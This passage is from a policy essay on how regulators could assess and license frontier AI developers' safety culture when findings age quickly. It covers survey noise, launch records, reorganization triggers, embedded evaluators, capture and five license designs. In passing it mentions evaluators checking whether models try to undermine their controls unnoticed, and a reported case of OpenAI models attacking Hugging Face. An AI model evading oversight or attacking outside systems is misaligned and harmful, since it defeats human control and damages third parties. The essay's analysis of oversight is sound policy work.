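| 4 (a tenth of the team) | 1.05 |

For comparison, the standard deviation between the chemical company's sites was only 0.20. A safety team could therefore go from typical to clearly worse without the survey detecting the change.

The second row shows what survey fatigue could do. If people tire of a monthly questionnaire and the response rate falls from 70 to 40 percent, the noise nearly doubles. The people who stop answering may also be the ones who have concluded that the surveys change nothing, which would bias the average.

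Surveying only a tenth of the staff each month, as TVA promised to do at Watts Bar, reduces this burden. That is sensible in a large department, but in a team of 40 it means surveying four people, whose managers could probably guess who said what. Assessors could pool several months of answers to get a steadier figure, but the evidence would then be older.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each monthly score has a 5 percent chance of crossing the warning line by luck, a team whose climate never changes has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Managers who have seen two false alarms may ignore the next warning.

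Staff can also learn which answers cause trouble, and a monthly survey gives them more chances to do so. Asking about events instead of opinions may help. "Did anyone on your team skip a planned test this month?" is harder to answer by reflex than "Does management take safety seriously?", though people can still lie.

Anthropic's use of a staff survey shows that poor design can undermine the evidence. In a February 2026 risk report, the company cited a survey of how employees used its models. METR (2026) concluded in May that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It added that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The survey covered productivity, on which employees have little reason to hide their views. It would be harder to get reliable answers about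 whether their bosses listen to bad news.

### Records that a company already keeps

Ordinary work leaves evidence of a company's safety culture. When an engineer reports a concern, the company records who handled it, how long that took and what changed. When a launch date arrives before a safety review is finished, someone decides whether to wait. An assessor could follow these records and decisions week by week without asking anyone to fill in a form.

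Some of the data needed for faster assessment already exists. OpenAI has run its anonymous hotline since April 2024, and its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible legal or policy violations. The company's written policy has a separate section on how it addresses AI safety concerns. Useful figures would include the typical time to close a safety concern, the share of concerns that led to a change, and the share that employees raised anonymously. A rise in anonymous reports might mean that people had stopped trusting their managers.

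Outsiders can't see these figures, and at some companies they may not be able to see the whistleblowing policy either. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish these policies, reported in an undated article that OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs but xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not.

Launch records also yield counts small enough to vary a lot by chance. Suppose a developer makes ten launches a quarter and, on average, two go ahead before the safety review is finished. The count will reach three or more in 32 percent of quarters by chance alone. If the culture worsens and the true average doubles to four, that will happen in 83 percent of quarters. A count of three is therefore a reason to look into those launches, but poor evidence that anything has changed. An assessor would learn much more from reading the three decisions than from the count.

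Managers can also improve the figures without improving the culture. They can close concerns quickly by rejecting them, or declare a review finished the day before launch. Worse figures can also reflect an improvement, as when ValuJet's staff apparently began to record defects they used to ignore. Assessors would therefore have to read a sample of the underlying cases each time, so this method takes more work than it seems to. They would also need definitions that stay the same through a reorganization, since a merged team may start to count "reviews" differently.

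### Triggers

An event-triggered assessment starts when a particular event occurs, regardless of the schedule. The obvious triggers are a new head of safety, the merger or closure of a safety team, a serious incident, and a rise in headcount by a set amount.

With the headcount trigger, faster-growing companies would be assessed more often. If a 25 percent rise in headcount started a new round, rounds would be 2.7 months apart at Anthropic's growth rate and almost three years apart at slow-growing Sizewell C. At both, newcomers would make up 20 percent of staff when a round began. The regulator would not need to predict growth or keep revising the schedule. It would make sense to count staff in the groups that train, test and release models, because the hiring of a thousand salespeople would be little evidence about those groups.

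Reviews triggered by changes to leaders and teams are harder to manage. If OpenAI had faced a review each time it replaced the leader of a safety group, or dissolved or merged one, press reports suggest it would have faced at least ten between May 2024 and July 2026, five of them between May and November 2024. If each had been a full nuclear-style assessment, a new one would often have begun before the previous report arrived, and OpenAI's safety staff would have spent much of 2024 giving interviews.

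A lighter first response would make event-triggered assessment workable. Britain's nuclear regulator reopened only the parts of its Sizewell C judgment that a change had affected. After a reorganization at an AI developer, assessors could take a week to establish who now owns each piece of safety work and who can delay a launch. They could return about three months later to ask how people behave under the new arrangement. An immediate culture survey would mostly record surprise at the announcement, and an assessment right after an accident has the same weakness.

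Triggers also depend on someone reporting the event, and OpenAI has not announced every change to its safety leadership. A developer that wanted to avoid a review could leave a post vacant, call a permanent head "interim", or split a merger into several small transfers. The FAA's experience with growing airlines suggests that fixed thresholds are safer than local discretion.

Event-triggered assessment can't catch slow drift, even if assessors notice every trigger. If reviewers approve each launch with slightly less testing than the one before, no single event marks the change. Some scheduled assessment has to continue alongside the triggers.

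### The *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for combining scheduled and event-triggered assessments. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He and his colleagues argue that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should write down the assumptions each conclusion depends on. They propose that a conclusion lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true.

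Applied to culture, this would mean replacing "the safety team can delay a launch" with "the safety team could delay a launch in March, while its head reported to the chief executive and reviewed every release." If the head began reporting to someone else in July, readers would know that the finding needed rechecking, even without proof that the culture had got worse.

Brundage and colleagues propose matching the pace of assessment to the pace of change. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, such as how a deployed model is configured. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. They class governance and safety culture as slower-moving, so these would get periodic deep assessments.

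That classification seems right for shared assumptions, since listed companies' cultures change little when executives join or leave, but it seems doubtful for governance. At OpenAI, the safety teams' reporting line changed within weeks in 2026. Their examples of events that should prompt a review don't include reorganizations, though a reorganization could easily count as a major change.

The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which state how much confidence an audit justifies. Higher levels rely less on what the company says about itself:

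| Level | Duration | Organizational work | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Reads documents; interviews key staff about reporting lines | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months | Reads release checklists and escalation logs; interviews staff across departments to compare practice with policy | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
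| 3, high | Several years | Reviews major decisions as they happen; assesses safety culture across departments | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but an explicit safety culture assessment appears only at level 3. Auditors at level 2 could still learn a good deal about culture, since their interviews might reveal a habit of cutting corners. However, they would have to assume that the parts of the company they sampled were typical and that nobody was deceiving them. For example, they might find a careful testing team and never visit the group that runs riskier models internally.

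The cost estimates are loose, as the proposal states. Several contributors work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for audits. But even if the costs were several times higher, money would probably not be the main obstacle. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Skilled assessors and access to the company may be harder to get than money.

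### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a sustained period with access close to an employee's. An evaluator already there when teams merge doesn't have to negotiate a visit or learn who everyone is. They may hear about the merger before it happens, watch the first argument about a launch date under the new boss, and compare it with the last one under the old boss.

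Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for embedding. Apollo, which tests AI models for covert misbehavior, points out that the way a company's staff handle and control a model often matters as much to the risk as what the model is like. An outsider who receives a finished model shortly before release can't examine how the staff work.

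Embedding evaluators could also reduce the problem of noisy results from small teams. At the pace of a nuclear assessment team, six evaluators could interview every member of a 40-person safety team within two weeks and repeat the interviews each quarter. They would learn people's reasons as well as their scores, and would not have to guess the views of the 30 percent who didn't respond.

Embedded evaluators have so far studied models and their risks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16, 2026 that the company had chosen Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run,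 Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of the four has a mandate to assess safety culture.

The terms would also make that difficult. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rule that Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest.

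This is an inconvenience when the question is about a model, because Apollo can often check an employee's remark against the training records. But it comes close to giving the company a veto when the question is about culture. If eight engineers say they are afraid to delay a launch, there may be no document that confirms it, so the company itself would have to attest that they are afraid.

The approved list does have one advantage. After the October dismissals, people on it at least know that they are allowed to talk.

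Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI screens the evaluators, can request redactions, and bars them from publishing results about models it uses only internally. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the full findings. A culture assessor could reasonably copy the terms involving the committee, because a board committee that reads an unredacted report can act on it while the public version is still being negotiated.

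Critics compare the program with Sam Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo came to share the complaint, and its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

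OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz reasonably argues that OpenAI deserves credit for voluntarily letting credible outsiders in, but that the program falls short of what Altman pledged. A first pilot with narrow terms is easier to excuse if the next one is broader, and Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

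Anthropic started a month earlier and seems to have gone further. It gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The terms had improved quickly. Working for METR under an older agreement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions.

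METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented the first results of the closer access. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and came out on November 5, within weeks of the period it describes. A lag of weeks is about as short as L can get for a careful report. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain how the redactions affected them, but readers could only partly check those conclusions.

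On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That judgment was 16 weeks old when the public read it. At Anthropic's growth rate, about a quarter of the staff would have joined in the meantime. Embedding shortens the time it takes to learn something, but publication can still take months, and developers have also asked for delays. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but the argument for delay is much weaker for a finding that managers punish dissent, which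 attackers can't exploit.

### Capture

Evaluators who stay for months may come to see the company as its employees do. They eat lunch with the people they assess, and may need those people's goodwill to get access again the next year. They may also stop noticing problems. After half a year, they may join in when staff joke about an ignored alarm, whereas a newcomer would ask about it.

Financial interests add to the risk. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. But Accenture, one of its evaluators, helps businesses and governments adopt AI and might not want to antagonize a leading supplier. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before the two agreed on an assessment. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests independence, but an evaluator that could be worth billions to the company it evaluates has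 an incentive to stay on good terms with it. Neither case shows that anyone softened a finding.

Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods between working for an auditor and working for a developer. At their third level, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit. Rotating evaluators would also help, but each new evaluator needs time to learn the organization, and that knowledge is a large part of the reason to embed evaluators in a company that changes every few months. One compromise would be to replace a third of the team every four months, so that it always includes someone who remembers the last reorganization and someone still unfamiliar with the company.

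Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a different worry, that embedding may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator could be well liked and have excellent information but still change nothing because nobody acts on the findings.

### Does constant assessment only measure mood?

If culture consists mostly of slow-changing assumptions, monthly surveys may mainly pick up reactions to recent events. Scores will move with a bonus round, a week of bad press or a popular manager's resignation, even when the underlying assumptions haven't changed. Worse, a regulator that receives a new figure each month may feel well informed and never commission slower interviews and observation.

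This is a strong objection to relying on frequent surveys alone. Surveys measure climate, and climate at the chemical plants did vary with recent incidents. Assessors can test how much of a score reflects mood by running the same survey twice, a month apart, in teams where nothing much has happened. If the two results differ by more than chance would explain, the survey is measuring something too short-lived to base a decision on.

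The objection is weaker against the other methods. People reveal their assumptions when they have to choose, and a team that repeatedly releases models before finishing their tests has probably come to regard those tests as optional, whatever its mood that month. An assessor learns more about assumptions by watching ten such decisions over a year than from a single week of interviews. Assessors learn about something that changes slowly by observing it often, provided they look at the whole series and don't react to each observation.

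Faster assessment is limited by how often a company faces hard decisions, which an assessor can't increase by running more surveys. If a safety team has a real dispute about a launch once every two months, a new safety head will have been through only three after half a year. Going by its recent record, OpenAI may well have appointed another safety head by then.

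## What kind of license could rest on findings that age quickly?

No jurisdiction appears to license frontier AI developers as of December 2026. China comes closest. A company there must pass a security assessment and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public, but that process concerns the service more than the company. In Europe and the United States, developers can train and release models without permission, provided they publish certain documents and report certain incidents. A few of these duties concern culture or internal organization.

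### What existing rules require

The only explicit provision on culture seems to be in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its chapter on safety and security promise to "promote a healthy risk culture". The code's examples of signs of such a culture are that leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions about risk, anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports lead to action. A survey of safety climate therefore already has some standing as evidence in European regulation. But the code does not specify how often to run the survey or what score would be too low, and companies can comply with the Act without signing the code, which Meta declined to sign.

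A neighboring measure may matter more in a reorganization. Under it, a company is presumed to have allocated responsibility for risk properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president. If it had relied on its safety leadership for this monitoring, it may have lost that presumption, though it could name a different executive or argue that the new arrangement works.

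California's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its internal governance. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it confidential summaries of the risks from using its own models internally. Employees who work on these risks have legal protection if they report a serious danger. Large developers must give them an anonymous channel for reports, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. These rules should make a good culture more likely, but the law doesn't require companies to find out whether employees trust the channel.

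One version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, would create a more personal duty by requiring large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and review by a board committee. They also promised to give the staff who oversee these controls enough power, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This is the closest the accord comes to the internal balance between safety and other goals. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced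 a way to enforce it, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* described the standards as voluntary.

Each company has agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. It also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and the public might wait a year for a finding.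 The auditors are also hired to examine the safety of models, so they may never ask how people treat a colleague who wants to delay a launch.

### The FRONTIER Act and the planned standards body

The most developed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would license auditors rather than developers. Three House Republicans and three House Democrats are sponsoring it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), every frontier developer would have to publish an account of the capabilities and risks of each new model it deploys, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending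 over three years, would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" for continuing assessment, and that organization could see unredacted records at any time.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have these auditors assess a developer's "governance policies and practices" as well as its handling of risk. The bill's summary doesn't mention culture, but practices could include a habit of approving launches before the tests are done. To get a license, an auditor would also have to explain how its methods will keep pace with "technological and organizational changes" in the industry, and it could lose the license if technology made those methods obsolete. Auditors would have a good reason to report problems early and in writing, because they could also lose the license if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless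 they had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

The bill also puts expiry dates on findings. The Secretary of Commerce can order restrictions on a model's development or use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and only a fresh finding can renew it. Even at Anthropic's rate of growth, most of the staff would be the same people after 90 days. But these orders concern an imminent danger from a particular model, so a merger of two teams would not justify one.

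Congress has made little progress on any of this. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), as of September the bill had been with House committees since its introduction on July 23. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee vote that month and new language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face, Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). At the end of the month, Duball described Congress as at an impasse and Trump as still opposed to federal legislation. If the act passed, it would override state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting at frontier developers, including much of California's. As summarized, none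 of its nine sections protects whistleblowers, so California's protections would matter even more if they survived.

Industry may move sooner. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body around the turn of the year, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, is a private body, but most stockbrokers must belong to it and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A standards body that AI companies can leave, and that answers only to them, would have much less power over its members.

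### Refusing a license takes more proof than sending inspectors

A regulator who refuses or withdraws a license has to defend the decision, possibly in court. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, an agency normally has to give a license holder written notice of what it did wrong and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to take the license away. The exceptions are willful violations and urgent dangers to the public. A court can also overturn a decision that ignored an important part of the problem. A company whose safety organization had changed since the assessment could argue that the regulator ignored the change, even if the company's safety culture was still bad.

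An applicant usually has to prove that it deserves a license, while an agency usually has to prove that a license should be revoked. A favorable assessment from last year may therefore not be enough to win a new license, and an unfavorable one may not be enough to revoke an existing license.

Courts rarely second-guess where an agency sends its inspectors, and a mistake there does less harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fresh fieldwork makes a regulator 90 percent confident that a company's culture is poor. Each month there is a 10 percent chance that the company changes so much that the old finding is useless, which would leave even odds. After n months, the regulator's confidence should be 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9^n.

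Suspending the license costs the company $300 million and prevents an expected $400 million of harm if the culture is poor. Suspension is worthwhile only while confidence that the culture is poor exceeds 75 percent. Extra inspections cost $1 million and prevent an expected $20 million of harm if the culture is poor, so they are worthwhile above 5 percent.

| Age of the finding | Confidence that the culture is poor | Suspension worthwhile? | Extra inspection worthwhile? |
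|---|---|---|---|
| New | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 months | 79% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 months | 71% | No | Yes |
| 12 months | 61% | No | Yes |

After about four and a half months, the findings no longer justify a suspension. At Watts Bar, the inspector general's contractor took longer than that just to publish a final report after briefing the plant's owner.

If a catastrophe might cost far more than $400 million, the culture finding adds very little to the case for suspension. A suspension that prevented an expected $40 billion of harm would be worthwhile at a confidence of less than 1 percent. By the same reasoning, the regulator should also suspend companies whose culture nobody has examined, since even odds are well above 1 percent. Stakes that high justify stopping every company until it can prove it is safe.

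### One company under five licenses

Some ways to write culture into a license differ in whether they call for refusal or inspection. Others avoid the problem of aging findings because the license expires or relies on different facts. Suppose a hypothetical developer is growing as fast as Anthropic. Assessors visit in November and find a good safety culture, and the company gets its license in January. In July it merges its safety and research teams under the head of research, and its safety head leaves.

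| Type of license | What culture decides | First formal step after July |
|---|---|---|
| Culture as a condition of entry | Whether the company gets a license | None |
| Culture as a continuing condition | Whether it keeps the license | A new assessment, then proof of a breach |
| Culture as a reason for inspection | How closely the regulator watches | A visit by inspectors |
| Confirmation after a defined change | Whether the old finding still counts | An application to confirm the license |
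| Structural facts | Nothing directly | A check of posts and powers |

A condition of entry works well on the day it applies. In January the finding is two months old, and about 15 percent of the staff have joined since the fieldwork. By July the figure is 48 percent, the safety team has merged into another department and its leader has left, but the license is still valid and the regulator can do little more than write to express concern. If the company had planned the merger for some time, it had good reason to wait until it had the license.

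Entry conditions also fit this industry badly because the companies that matter most are already operating. A new airline can't fly until it has a certificate. If OpenAI or Anthropic failed its first assessment, the regulator would have to either shut down a company with a large staff and many customers or let it operate without a license while it improved. Refusing a license would therefore have much the same effect as revoking one, and courts would probably scrutinize it just as closely.

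If the company has to maintain a good culture for as long as it holds the license, the regulator can start to act in July, but the process is slow. Assessors wait for the shock of the merger to pass, return in October and report in November. If the report is unfavorable, the regulator gives notice and allows the company two months, until January, to improve. A hearing follows in April. By then, 39 percent of the staff have joined since the October fieldwork, and the company has perhaps appointed a new safety head, who testifies that things have changed. This may be true, and the regulator's best reply would be another assessment, whose findings would age in the same way.

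A continuing license condition is still useful when it rests on conduct. A regulation forbids nuclear plants to retaliate against employees who raise concerns, whereas the NRC's policy statement on safety culture is not binding. If the merged department punished an engineer in September for objecting to a launch, a hearing the following April could establish what had happened. That finding would stay true as staff come and go, though it would become weaker evidence about the current organization.

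Under the third type of license, findings about culture can only change how closely the regulator watches the company. Inspectors arrive within days of the merger and ask who now decides whether a model is ready. They might find that safety researchers join discussions earlier than before, as OpenAI's chief research officer expected from its own merger, and end the inspection. Or they might find that the head of research approved two launches before the safety review was complete. If a published framework or a license condition forbids that, the regulator can punish the violation without proving anything about culture. If the suspicion is wrong, the company loses a few weeks to interviews, and nobody has to defend an old finding in court.

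The regulator might keep inspecting and never act. The FAA inspected ValuJet's maintenance nearly 50 times a month but didn't stop the airline's growth until ten weeks before the crash. Similarly, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to have to fix the deficiencies that testers find. A license that can't be refused over a developer's safety culture would therefore need other rules that inspectors can enforce, and few such rules exist for AI.

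### Licenses that need confirmation

A license could instead lapse, or need confirmation, when the company changes in a way the license specifies. Britain's nuclear regulator can review certain reorganizations before they happen, and an AI regulator could do the same with the July merger. The company would apply in May or June, explain who could delay a launch after the merger, and wait for a decision. The departure of the safety head needs a different rule, because a company can't ask permission for a resignation. The license could require the company to report the departure within days, appoint a deputy, and fill the post by a deadline.

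FINRA already has something like this for growth. A brokerage firm needs FINRA's approval for a material change in business operations, but a safe harbor generally lets a firm with more than ten people involved in sales increase their number by up to 30 percent in a year, or by ten people if that is more, without applying. Anthropic has recently been growing by 30 percent every 3.2 months. Under a similar rule, it would have to apply to the regulator several times a year unless the threshold were higher or the rule counted only the groups that train and release models.

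The advantage of this design is that nobody has to prove the culture has got worse. The license rested on a finding about two separate teams that no longer exist, so the company has to show again that its arrangements are sound. The design also gives the company a strong reason to report a reorganization to the regulator, provided the penalty for hiding one is severe.

A license set to expire automatically may not end on schedule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, when a company applies in time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the old license generally stays in force until the agency decides. If the agency took a year, the company could operate for that year on a finding that was supposed to have expired. Congress could instead let the old license expire while the application is pending, but then a slow agency could stop a company from operating by failing to decide.

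The number of confirmations is also a problem. If each change to the leaders or structure of OpenAI's safety teams had made a license provisional for 90 days, press reports suggest the license would have been provisional for more than half of the time between May 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI's managers might respond by reorganizing less often, which would be good if the changes were careless but bad if they were fixing something. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring confirmation only for changes that remove somebody's power to delay a launch, and a notice for the rest.

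### Licensing on structural facts

The fifth license requires the company to have a named officer who is responsible for safety and can stop a launch, and to protect employees from retaliation for raising concerns. The company's culture is not a condition. American airlines already follow a similar rule. They must have qualified people in certain posts, including a director of safety, and must notify the FAA within ten days if one of those posts changes hands or becomes vacant.

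In the invented case, the regulator would know about the vacancy before the end of July. It would read the new reporting lines and ask whether the next safety officer could stop a launch that the head of research wanted. If not, the company would be in breach, and the company's own document would be the evidence. The regulator would not have to claim that anyone's values had changed. Structural facts may go out of date faster than culture does, but the regulator can check them again in a day.

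AI companies have already made some promises that a license could build on. By December 2025, twelve had published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of these set conditions for halting plans to deploy a model and eight set conditions for halting its development. A license would also have to specify who can declare that those conditions are met. Otherwise, a company could follow its policy and still leave that decision to someone who wants the launch to go ahead.

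The obvious weakness is that a company can comply only on paper, as with the Tennessee Valley Authority's unused procedures against retaliation. A company could name a safety officer who has the power to stop a launch but knows that using it would end their career. Inspectors can test for this to some extent by asking when the officer last delayed something, what happened next and whether the officer's bonus depends on launches. This means assessing culture again, but by asking about events.

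Legal protection for employees is harder to verify than a title. In the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals, a license condition against retaliation would have let a regulator examine the company's evidence in private, though it would not have made the case simpler. California's protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks. After the July merger, a researcher may spend one day a week on such work, which could make it unclear whether she is covered on the other days.

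### Is culture a fair ground for a legal decision?

The strongest reason to use culture findings is that the alternatives, such as model evaluations, also age. METR's judgment that Anthropic's models posed a low risk was 16 weeks old when the public read it. In that time, a developer may release another model that the old test results don't cover. It is then useful to know whether the same people are likely to test the new model carefully, which is information about the organization. A regulator who rejects culture findings because they expire would have to apply the same standard to model evaluations.

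Culture also affects how people follow every other rule. Two companies can have identical frameworks, but an engineer who finds a problem the evening before a launch may report it at only one of them. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models attacked Hugging Face. If that account is right, staff had information a regulator would have wanted, and asking them might have been the quickest way to get it.

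In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the related argument that the law should regulate the company and not the model. They proposed rules for companies that spend heavily on AI research and development, partly because thresholds based on the computing power used to develop a single model go out of date quickly, and partly because some dangers arise inside the company before it releases anything. A regulator that oversees the whole company would naturally look at its management and incentives too.

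There is a good case for starting with the model. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute is the best available first filter, since it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and regulators can measure it early. A spending threshold might also miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, and how well a company is run doesn't determine whether its model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act uses both approaches, covering any company that trains a model above a computing threshold and adding duties according to revenue and spending. Neither threshold determines whether culture should count, because a law can regulate companies entirely through posts, procedures and audits.

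Some objections to using culture as a legal ground concern proof. Findings about culture depend on assessors' judgment, and even when several assessors agree, a company's lawyers would ask who gave which answers. Assessors who had promised anonymity couldn't tell them, so the company couldn't question the witnesses, but without that promise employees would be less honest. A structural fact, such as a vacant post, can be proved without relying on assessors' judgment or anonymous testimony.

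A vague standard is also open to political misuse. A government that disliked a developer's public statements could more easily find its culture "unhealthy" than invent a failed test. A law can limit this risk, as the FRONTIER Act does for its emergency powers. The Secretary has to justify an order at a hearing, the company can go to a federal court, and Congress receives each order. These safeguards work best when there is a specific claim to examine, so they would protect a company less well if the question were whether its people had the right attitude.

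Making a license depend on culture could also make the evidence less reliable. Many employees of frontier developers own shares, so they would have a financial reason to answer favorably on a survey that could decide the license. An unhappy group could threaten to give damaging answers unless it got what it wanted. Neither pressure would distort the answers every time, but an assessor could no longer take them at face value, and the people best placed to describe a real problem would have the most to lose by doing so. People have less reason to lie when a bad answer leads only to an inspection.
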